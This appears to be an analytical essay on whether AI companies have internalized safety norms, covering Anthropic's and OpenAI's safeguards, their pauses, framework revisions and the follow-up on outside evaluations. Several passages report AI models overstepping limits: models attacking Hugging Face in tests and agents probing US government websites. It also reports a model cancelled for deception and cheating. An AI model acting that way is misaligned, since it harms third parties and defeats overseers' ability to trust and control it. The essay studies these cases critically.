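Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the safeguards the company took on. Separate programs called classifiers now check requests and answers as they pass through the system, and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They use what Anthropic calls a "moderate" amount of extra computing power, and they sometimes block harmless questions. The company also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed and would be easier to catch.

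Anthropic therefore gave up computing power, engineering time and some convenience for its customers, but it did not report delaying the launch. The first item on the checklist has a flaw, because it favours companies that prepare badly. Anthropic had the safeguards ready because it started early, whereas a company that ignored the problem until the last minute would have had a visible and expensive delay.

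The uncertainty makes the case more informative. Anthropic called the decision proactive and said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But by its own summary, the policy requires stricter safeguards whenever the company has not shown that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, so Anthropic was probably following its rule rather than exceeding it. That is still fairly good evidence of internalization, since a company looking for a way out could have argued that nobody had proved the model dangerous. The decision looks less voluntary in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical forum post, which says evaluators had found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

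Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary. In February 2026, nine months later, it reported that it was still improving them and that they had come at "reasonable costs". It doubted that it could afford the safeguards for more dangerous models on its own. The case therefore shows that Anthropic kept the safeguards rule when it was affordable, but doesn't show what the company would do if the rule threatened its business.

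### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI gave up more in August 2026, with a pause that news reports linked to the "Critical" cybersecurity rating of its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's own accounts, mainly *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), give a more complicated order of events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | After its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal tests, OpenAI began restricting research and training |
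| 7 August | OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and slowed its development |
| 18 August | OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
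| 3 September | OpenAI began releasing Astra in phases |

The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra was not involved. The large run stayed on hold for longer, but OpenAI restarted it four days before confirming the Critical rating. So OpenAI paused in response to an accident and a suspicion about Astra, and the pause was largely over by the time it confirmed that suspicion.

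The stopping rule still seems to have played a part, since Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development for safety reasons. The suspicion about Astra was enough for OpenAI to act, much as uncertainty had been for Anthropic.

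OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. The company also moved safety and alignment research into its new, more secure systems before other work, which is the kind of budget decision included in the checklist.

Astra also improved, at least on OpenAI's tests. In a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, it refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI chose the tests, wrote the new requirements and decided when it had met them. Neither account mentions an outside body approving the restart.

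The delay did not obviously weaken OpenAI's competitive position either. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first saying the model might be critical. It claimed that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay of weeks, but little evidence of whether it would accept a delay of a year.

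A less visible change at OpenAI may be better evidence that the norm has become a habit. When the company's monitoring finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing is therefore the default, and staff do not have to persuade an executive that it is worth the delay. The procedure halts only that activity, not the whole model.

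OpenAI held back twice more in September. It paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, and said it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

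The cancellation is a stronger case than the August pause in one respect, since OpenAI gave up a product and the reports do not mention a threshold that forced it to. But the company had less to lose than usual, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

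### Missing documents and unadmitted breaches

Companies can also show how seriously they take a rule by what they publish with a model. xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card, in July 2025, is the clearest failure among the companies with frameworks. Publishing a card would have taken little effort, so xAI did not face a hard choice between safety and a launch.

Safety documents are also scarce for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four agents in an index had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose frameworks are also the oldest. A developer that publishes no card for an agent has not necessarily broken a promise, because the underlying model may have its own card. Even so,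 the habit of writing these documents seems strongest among the companies that have done it longest, and it has not spread far.

A system card published on time may soon be out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter outside assessment, finds that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks, and that system cards often leave out details of method. OpenAI did better with Astra. It published a safety overview on the day of release, and the system card lists dated changes from later that month, including a note that some alignment tests had changed.

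Developers admit to breaking a commitment much less often than they report misbehaving models. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents under a new system for reporting misalignment, according to The New York Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). These reports are useful, but they describe what the models did and are not admissions in the checklist's sense, which would describe a promise the company failed to keep.

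OpenAI came closer in its accounts of the Hugging Face attack. It acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools, and said that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had therefore protected its products better than its experiments. It presented this gap as a lesson for the future and did not say whether the gap had violated its Preparedness Framework.

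### What companies do with outside findings

Single cases can mislead, because companies publicize their restraint more readily than their lapses. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, offers a broader test. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They looked for public evidence that companies had acted on the problems described in them.

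The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. A response counted as proper only if the company publicly described a specific and proportionate remedy, such as a change to the model or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86 percent.

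Under this definition, a developer that fixed a flaw without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. The 86 percent is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often companies ignored significant findings. Some of the reports may also predate the first framework, which Anthropic published six months into the period.

The result is still hard to reconcile with companies having internalized the scrutiny rule. If they routinely acted on outside findings, they would probably keep a public record of which finding led to which fix, because the record would be easy to keep and make them look good. Governments did not ensure follow-up. The study documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those involved binding action. The study suggests borrowing formal rules for response and follow-up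 from industries such as food, drugs and transport.

Developers also do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 percent were internal. In some cases developers helped fund the outside evaluators. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. That concern may be genuine, but evaluators are a weak check on a company if they need its permission to publish unfavorable results.

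Inspection of developers has become somewhat closer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside a developer, with access to its staff, documents and internal systems, because tests through an external interface miss much of what happens there. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes this as a voluntary step, but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

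### Companies, safety staff and the profession

A company's safety staff may internalize a rule long before its executives do. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. The New York Times first reported the story, which Business Standard also published as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

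The two employees treated careful monitoring as part of running a test properly, while the executives weighed it against the schedule and chose the schedule. These emails are the most direct evidence against internalization at OpenAI, because they record a decision that the company did not expect outsiders to see. The August pause came after the attack had proved the employees right, so OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds. Later internal emails would be better evidence of that than public statements.

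David Robinson saw the same problem from a more senior position. He had helped to draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases before he resigned. According to 王 (2026), in *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, he wrote in an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026 that the company rushed from one launch to the next without the careful controls he thought it needed. OpenAI had a framework and safety reports, but the person in charge of them did not think the rules governed the work. Outsiders who saw only the reports would have thought the procedure was working.

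Anthropic has lost safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). He did not give a specific reason for leaving. Resignations like these suggest that the people who leave hold the norm strongly, but they also leave the company with fewer such people.

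OpenAI's framework has at least remained in use after many of its early champions left. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes several departures in 2024 and 2025, including those of Jan Leike, John Schulman and Lilian Weng. The framework still helped to slow Astra in 2026, so it did not depend entirely on the people who were there at the start.

OpenAI's decision to split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, is harder to interpret. The split came weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, and senior staff in other teams took responsibility for particular risks, such as biology or cybersecurity. An internalized norm might well look like this, with safety becoming part of everyone's job. But no single team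 now has an overview of all the risks, and a duty that many people share is easy to neglect. Outsiders could judge the change better if they knew whether the staff now responsible for these risks can block a release.

Outside the companies, a professional standard is beginning to form. In September 2026 more than 100 experts signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside leading developers (International Business Times' *More Than 100 AI Experts Sign a Letter* (2026)). Methods are also converging. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a typical procedure in which internal teams assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. But the standard still depends on what employers allow, because nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model and no professional body can bar an engineer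 who skips the tests.

New companies provide another test of whether the profession has internalized the norm, because staff can carry it with them when they change jobs. Schulman and Weng, who had both led safety work at OpenAI, later joined Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. The start-up was not among the twelve companies with frameworks on METR's December 2025 list, but it may not have been building frontier models, in which case the norm did not apply to it. All twelve companies on the list signed the Seoul commitments, so none is a clear example of unprompted adoption.

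### Prudence and habit

Nearly all of this restraint took place in public. OpenAI paused after a notorious attack, while lawmakers and experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. Anthropic activated ASL-3 under a policy that journalists and rivals could read. A sceptic can reasonably say that both companies were protecting themselves, and that such prudence will last only as long as people are watching. The emails support this view, since OpenAI's executives prioritized the schedule when they thought the exchange was private.

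The usual reply is that people often start a habit out of prudence. A driver who first wore a seat belt to avoid a fine may now put it on without thinking. Similarly, a company that adds monitoring to satisfy its critics has to hire people to run it, and those people come to see it as a normal part of the work. New employees never learn to work without it. Finnemore and Sikkink's theory allows for this, because internalization does not have to begin with a noble motive.

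The reply explains how internalization could happen but does not show that it has. Putting on a seat belt takes a second, but a developer that pauses a training run loses money every day. Habits that cost money need more support, and executives are likely to reconsider them whenever a rival moves ahead. OpenAI's pauses were also far from automatic, since senior people debated them and announced them to the press. For now, prudence explains the large decisions at least as well as habit does. The case for habit is stronger for routine safeguards, such as Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which operate every day without announcement.

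### Scores by company and rule

The scores below are judgements based on the public record up to November 2026. A 2 means the company has followed the rule at a real sacrifice. A 1 means it has followed the rule while giving up little, or has a mixed record, and a 0 means the record mostly counts against it. A question mark means outsiders have too little evidence to judge. No company gets a 2 for publication, because publishing a framework requires so little sacrifice.

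| Company | Publication | Testing | Safeguards | Stopping | Scrutiny | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 2 | ? | 1 | Whether Opus 4 would have waited if its safeguards had not been ready |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | How often executives have overruled warnings from staff |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 1 | ? | ? | 1 | Whether a weak safety case has ever held up a release |
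| Meta | 1 | 1 | ? | ? | 1 | Whether any model has come close to its critical threshold |
| Amazon | 1 | 1 | ? | ? | ? | Whether a test result has ever changed a launch |
| xAI | 1 | ? | ? | ? | 0 | Which tests it ran on Grok 4 before release |

OpenAI's score of 2 for stopping is the most debatable. It rests on three decisions made within about three months, all under heavy public pressure, and a reader who gives more weight to the emails could fairly lower it to 1. Anthropic gets a question mark for the same rule because it has no comparable pause on record and has dropped its promise to pause. It did restrict the release of its Mythos model, but limiting who can use a model is closer to a safeguard than to a pause.

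## Telling erosion of the norm from ordinary revision

A company can weaken the norm by rewriting its framework, without breaking any promise. But developers revise their frameworks often, and some revisions only correct mistakes, so a change of wording doesn't by itself show that the norm is weakening.

### How norms decline

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle has no stage for decline, and other scholars later tried to add one. In 2009 Ryder McKeown argued that American policy was slowly killing the norm against torture, a process he called norm regress. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn studied norms that had disappeared, such as the one against using mercenaries. Their 2016 paper, *Norm challenges and norm death*, compared six cases to find out why some challenges abolish a norm and others only limit it. They found that when a norm is not part of an international negotiating system, challengers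 act by not complying with it. AI developers have no such system, and a company that dislikes a rule can edit its own document.

Alan Bloomfield called people who resist new norms "antipreneurs". They often have an advantage because they are defending the status quo. Mistral's chief executive, who dismisses warnings about extreme risks as a distraction, fits the description. But some of the companies that have weakened the stopping rule were its earliest adopters, and the term fits them less well.

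*Why norms rarely die* argues, in reply to McKeown and to Panke and Petersohn, that the norms they wrote about are still alive. Compliance rises and falls, and governments add exceptions to a norm or extend it to new kinds of behaviour. On this view, one new exception in a safety framework is weak evidence that the norm is dying.

Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann's *Things we lost in the fire* (2013) distinguishes disputes about how a norm applies to a particular case from disputes about whether the norm is valid at all. The first kind leaves the norm unquestioned, while the second often weakens it if the dispute continues. For example, two people who disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold both accept that thresholds matter, but someone who argues that no company should ever have to hold back a model is disputing the stopping rule itself.

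Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, later tested the distinction and added that norms stay robust under disputes about application only if those disputes don't become permanent. The book covers four current norms, including the ban on torture and the moratorium on commercial whaling, and two historical cases, privateering and the slave trade. In the current cases, challengers began to dispute a norm's validity when they thought international institutions had treated them unfairly. In the historical cases, the challengers' power mattered more. Both findings are worrying for AI safety commitments, because the companies that have weakened their pledges are among the most powerful developers, and some complain that their rivals are not bound.

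### Scoring a revision

Scholars also disagree about how to measure a norm's strength. According to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), some look at law and institutions, others at compliance, and others at agreement among the actors, and they often reach different conclusions. The scheme below measures only a framework's wording, which outsiders can check.

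| Dimension | Stricter wording | Looser wording |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of obligation | "Will", "must" | "Aim to", "may" |
| Precision | A stated figure or test | "Appropriate", "sufficient" |
| Risks covered | More dangers, or thresholds that a model reaches sooner | Fewer dangers, or higher thresholds |
| Release conditions | No exceptions, or narrow ones | The company may relax its rules if, for example, a rival does |
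| Outside scrutiny | Promised audits and published results | Outside review when the company chooses |

A change's score depends on how it would affect a company that wants to do as little as possible. The change scores "down" if the new wording lets the company do something the old wording ruled out, and "up" if it rules out something the old wording allowed. A change that does neither, or does both to a similar extent, is neutral.

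If Northlight changes "we will not release the model until the filters work" to "we aim not to release the model until the filters work", the change scores down. Adding a list of the viruses its tests must cover scores up, and renaming its risk levels is neutral. Upward and downward scores should not be added together, because new tests don't make up for a clause that lets the company ignore the results. The scores also measure only how strict a change is, and stricter rules aren't always better.

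### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates from 18 December 2023, and version 2 from 15 April 2025. When OpenAI rated Astra in September 2026, it still used version 2's definition of critical cyber capability. The table gives scores for the main changes between the two versions.

| Dimension | December 2023 | April 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Safety drills, recommended at least yearly | Drills "deprioritized" | Down |
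| Obligation | Develop a Critical model further only if safeguards cut its risk to "high" | Halt until Critical safeguards are specified, then apply them during development | Neutral |
| Precision | Risk after safeguards must be "medium" or lower before release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Down |
| Precision | Retest whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Test before release, and at chosen points in development | Down |
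| Risks | Persuasion has its own risk levels | Persuasion handled outside the framework | Down |
| Risks | Nuclear and radiological weapons and self-copying have risk levels | All are research topics without thresholds | Down |
| Risks | Critical if the model lets "anyone" make a known biological weapon | The same ability is only High | Down |
| Risks | Critical if the model can exploit flaws "across all software projects" | Critical if it can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Up |
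| Risks | Little on models that act against instructions | Safeguards against this before large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability | Up |
| Release conditions | No exception for rivals' conduct | Safeguards adjustable if a rival lacks comparable ones | Down |
| Scrutiny | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing "when available and feasible" | Down |
| Scrutiny | Reports go to the board and staff | Public account of tests and reasoning for major releases | Up |

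Eight changes score down, three score up and one is neutral. Another coder might split or combine some of these changes, so the totals matter less than where the losses occur. OpenAI had losses on every dimension and also had gains on two of them, risks and scrutiny.

Version 2 removed the defined level to which OpenAI had to reduce a model's risk before release, but it did not start to allow dangerous models that OpenAI had previously banned. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it took suitable precautions. This comparison is easy to misread because the two ratings measure different things. In 2023, "medium" described the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with highly dangerous abilities if its safeguards were good enough. "High"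 in version 2 describes what the model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards.

OpenAI made this change because it came to think its planned method for measuring the remaining risk, repeating its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, was flawed. It now assesses each safeguard separately, which is probably a better way to find weaknesses. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore describes the new requirements as stronger. A critical forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agrees that the new version is clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it points out that OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". Outsiders therefore have less to hold the company to under version 2, even though it gives OpenAI's staff better instructions.

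The stricter cyber threshold may have affected Astra's classification. OpenAI reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. That fits "many hardened real-world critical systems" much better than "all software projects". Astra might still have been Critical under the 2023 wording, because both versions also count a model as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets by itself.

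OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not meet the new criteria for severe harm, which require immediate or irreversible harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It relies instead on banning the use of its products for political campaigning and on monitoring for misuse. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the 2023 version had described a Critical model as one that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Harmful manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote for legal compliance in May 2026, so the law seems to have restored part of what OpenAI removed voluntarily.

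### The clause about rivals

The most important loosening is in version 2's section on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what already exists. For example, if a rival releases a model that can help novices make biological weapons and has almost no filters, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards against that danger, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are.

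These conditions are stricter than the news coverage suggested. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, but did not mention in the same passage that some safeguards would have to remain. A serious argument for the clause is that if anyone can already download a dangerous model, a filter on OpenAI's version prevents little harm and may block useful research.

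But the clause makes the least careful developer the reference point for everyone else. If OpenAI's safeguards are much stronger than the rival's, OpenAI can weaken them considerably and still be more protective than the rival. Other developers with similar clauses could do the same, each pointing to the same rival. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the overall risk has risen.

A less noticed passage has no such conditions. OpenAI's internal safety advisers consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when they decide whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness could therefore affect the decision even if OpenAI doesn't use the marginal-risk clause or announce anything.

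In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, the clause is a challenge to how the norm applies rather than to its validity, since OpenAI still accepts that dangerous models need safeguards. But some developer will probably always have weaker safeguards, so the exception could become permanent. *International Norm Disputes* finds that disputes about application stop being harmless when exceptions become permanent. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its statements on Astra in August and September 2026.

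OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", but it did not mention a new version when it confirmed Astra's rating two weeks later. Axios described most of the framework as dating to 2023, although OpenAI had reworded many of its thresholds in April 2025. OpenAI may have weakened its framework by revising it too slowly. The next version will score up if it turns the measures OpenAI took that summer, such as monitoring every training run that uses tools, into firm requirements, and down if it only describes them.

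### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind had less to give up because its first framework never firmly required it to pause work. The early 2025 version rates as weaker on release conditions because it includes a warning about what other organizations might do. The open-ended conditions in version 3.0 are about as strong as those in the original.

Google DeepMind's later revisions cover more risks. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with adding manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Version 3.1 is also more precise because it adds a tier of capability levels. Outside scrutiny seems not to have improved much, and the institute could not tell whether any internal body can stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind has covered new dangers while making its promise to hold back more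 conditional.

### The evidence across companies

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index suggests that this pattern is common among the leading developers. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers noted that some of the pause pledges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened now depended on competitors. They called the retreat a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Russell went further and said companies now planned to release systems even when this was demonstrably unsafe. That overstates OpenAI's clause, which rules out any change that would meaningfully increase overall risk.

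The overall scores do not show the retreat. The table compares the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, with those that eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported a year later.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |

All three companies scored slightly higher in the year when, according to the reviewers, the industry's leaders were retreating from their pledges. Small differences may reflect changes in the panel or the questions. A company can also offset a weaker stopping rule with better testing and more disclosure, so an average grade is a poor way to detect the erosion of a single rule.

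The index is not neutral either, because the Future of Life Institute designed it partly to pressure companies through their reputations. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This is a good reason to treat the grades with caution, but it matters less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can check that finding by comparing the old and new documents.

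On 7 July 2026, the day Axios covered the index, Iowa Public Radio carried *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a national NPR item about companies that had "quietly backed away" from safety protocols. Its summary mentions only a "new third-party review", but the date and finding match the index, so the review is probably the index itself and not independent confirmation. "Quietly" is only partly fair, since OpenAI published a list of its main changes and Anthropic openly explained why it had dropped its pause commitment.

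### Drift without new wording

A norm can also erode while its text stays the same. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one such process the normalization of deviance, after studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals on earlier flights. Although nobody disputed the importance of safety, each flight that landed safely made the damage seem more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

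*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, from September 2026, applies the idea to AI companies. It draws on *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and identifies four causes of drift: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, information that doesn't reach decision-makers, and overseers who lose their independence. The paper argues that all four are present in AI companies, which mostly write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

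The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure drift inside any AI company. Its three historical cases all ended in disaster, so they show how drift can happen but not how often it leads to harm. Other organizations may have had the same problems and corrected them in time.

The paper is still useful because it suggests asking who bears the burden of proof. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the company's safety advisers must be confident that the safeguards are sufficient before they recommend a release, so the written rule still places the burden on those who want to release the model. But senior executives can decide without the advisers. If the executives began to require proof of danger before delaying a model, the norm would have weakened even though the text had not changed.

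### What a justified loosening would look like

Companies reply that they always meant to change their frameworks as evidence came in, and the documents support this. OpenAI called its first version a "living document" and its risk levels "speculative", and the Seoul commitments included an expectation that each company's approach would evolve. OpenAI wrote that first version before it had any models near the higher thresholds, so some of its rules were bound to be wrong. Treating every deletion as erosion would also discourage companies from making firm promises.

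The reply shows that revision is legitimate in general, but it can't justify a particular change. A loosening is easier to defend if it meets these conditions:

- The evidence is about the danger or the test, rather than the cost of safeguards or the conduct of rivals.
- The company publishes the evidence, and outsiders can check it.
- The change goes no further than the evidence.
- The company makes the change before a model reaches the threshold, or applies it only to later models.

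For example, Northlight might promise extra safeguards for any model that passes a written virology exam, then run a trial in which people without scientific training try harmless laboratory tasks. Those using the model do no better than those using a search engine, and an outside group repeats the trial with the same result. Northlight could reasonably replace the exam with the practical test, as long as it kept its promise to add safeguards if a later model did help untrained people with the tasks. It would have a much weaker case if it dropped the exam the week before a launch because a competitor had no such rule.

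OpenAI's first framework had a good procedure for telling erosion from ordinary revision. Staff who proposed a change had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. Version 2 requires the company's safety advisers to review changes, but it no longer mentions evidence against the changes.

Under these conditions, OpenAI had a fair case for abandoning its old way of measuring the remaining risk, but not for leaving the acceptable level undefined. It also had a partly convincing reason for moving nuclear weapons to a research category, since much of the necessary knowledge is classified and OpenAI says it will consult the government. The marginal-risk clause fails the first condition because it depends on what rivals do. The clause might still be sensible for OpenAI, but the norm would weaken each time a company used one like it.

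The weaker promise on outside audits is the hardest change to defend. The change log in version 2 lists twelve key changes, including the removal of persuasion, the lower priority for safety drills and the marginal-risk clause. It does not mention the audits or the rule about retesting when computing power doubles. Without a stated reason, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI learned that audits were impractical or just no longer wanted to promise them.

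## A worked example: Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy

OpenAI loosened parts of its framework, but Anthropic, the first company to adopt the norm, withdrew the norm's strongest rule. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains a general promise to pause when safeguards fall behind a model's abilities. This is a hard case for life-cycle theory. In the theory, early adopters bring others along, but Anthropic gave up the rule partly because it could not count on others to follow.

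### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It will keep or improve its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what other developers do. Stricter measures for more capable models have become recommendations for the whole industry. For example, once AI can automate much of AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that even a leading state is unlikely to steal the model's weights. Anthropic will promote these recommendations but does not promise to follow them if other developers don't.

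The new policy also added Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report must assess the overall danger from Anthropic's public models and from internal models that pose significantly more risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that danger. The policy introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that Anthropic does not treat as firm commitments but will publicly grade itself on. It also added a promise to make a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if Anthropic can do so at similar cost.

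The wording on pausing changed along with the wording on rivals:

| Version | On pausing | On rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety procedures lag | Anthropic may loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "we will pause training" until ASL-3 security is in place | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
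| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic must delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals have strong safety measures |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "we would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too | Same two situations |

Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, trace the clause on rivals to the first version of the policy, where it covered cases such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened it to cover any developer that was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The clause was in a footnote, and few people seem to have noticed it. Anthropic had therefore made the stopping rule more conditional sixteen months before dropping it.

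Version 3.0 also reversed the default for a developer that doesn't know how close its rivals are. Suppose Northlight is the first company to build a model that can automate AI research, and it cannot yet protect the weights from a foreign intelligence service. It doesn't know whether a careless rival is three months or a year behind. Anthropic's old policy would have required Northlight to hold back unless it could show that the rival was about to reach the same threshold. The new policy would require a delay only if Northlight had clear evidence that no rival would get there soon. Without that evidence, Northlight may continue, provided it explains its reasoning in a Risk Report.

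### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, added the sentence about considering a pause. Anthropic called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause, and the sentence does not require the company to do anything. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This is probably the most useful of the later changes, because the company's executives are no longer the only ones who can decide when a report gets an outside review.

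In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model had to give "significant" help to a capable team to meet it. Now a model must be able to replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, which is harder and so loosens the policy. The change also tightens the policy, because the weapon need only threaten harm comparable to COVID-19, whereas the old threshold required far worse.

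Version 3.4, in July, reduced the number of staff entitled to see unredacted Risk Reports. All regular-clearance employees had that right under version 3.0. Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 and gives the others a lightly redacted copy. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for the change. But it had relied on staff to object if the public version hid something important, and fewer of them can now do so.

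Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July. Under the July wording, even if AI tools have made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, a model does not cross the threshold if other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic admits that the idea has "proven difficult to operationalize".

### Scoring the changes

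Scored in the same way as OpenAI's revision, the main differences between version 2.2 and the 2026 versions are these:

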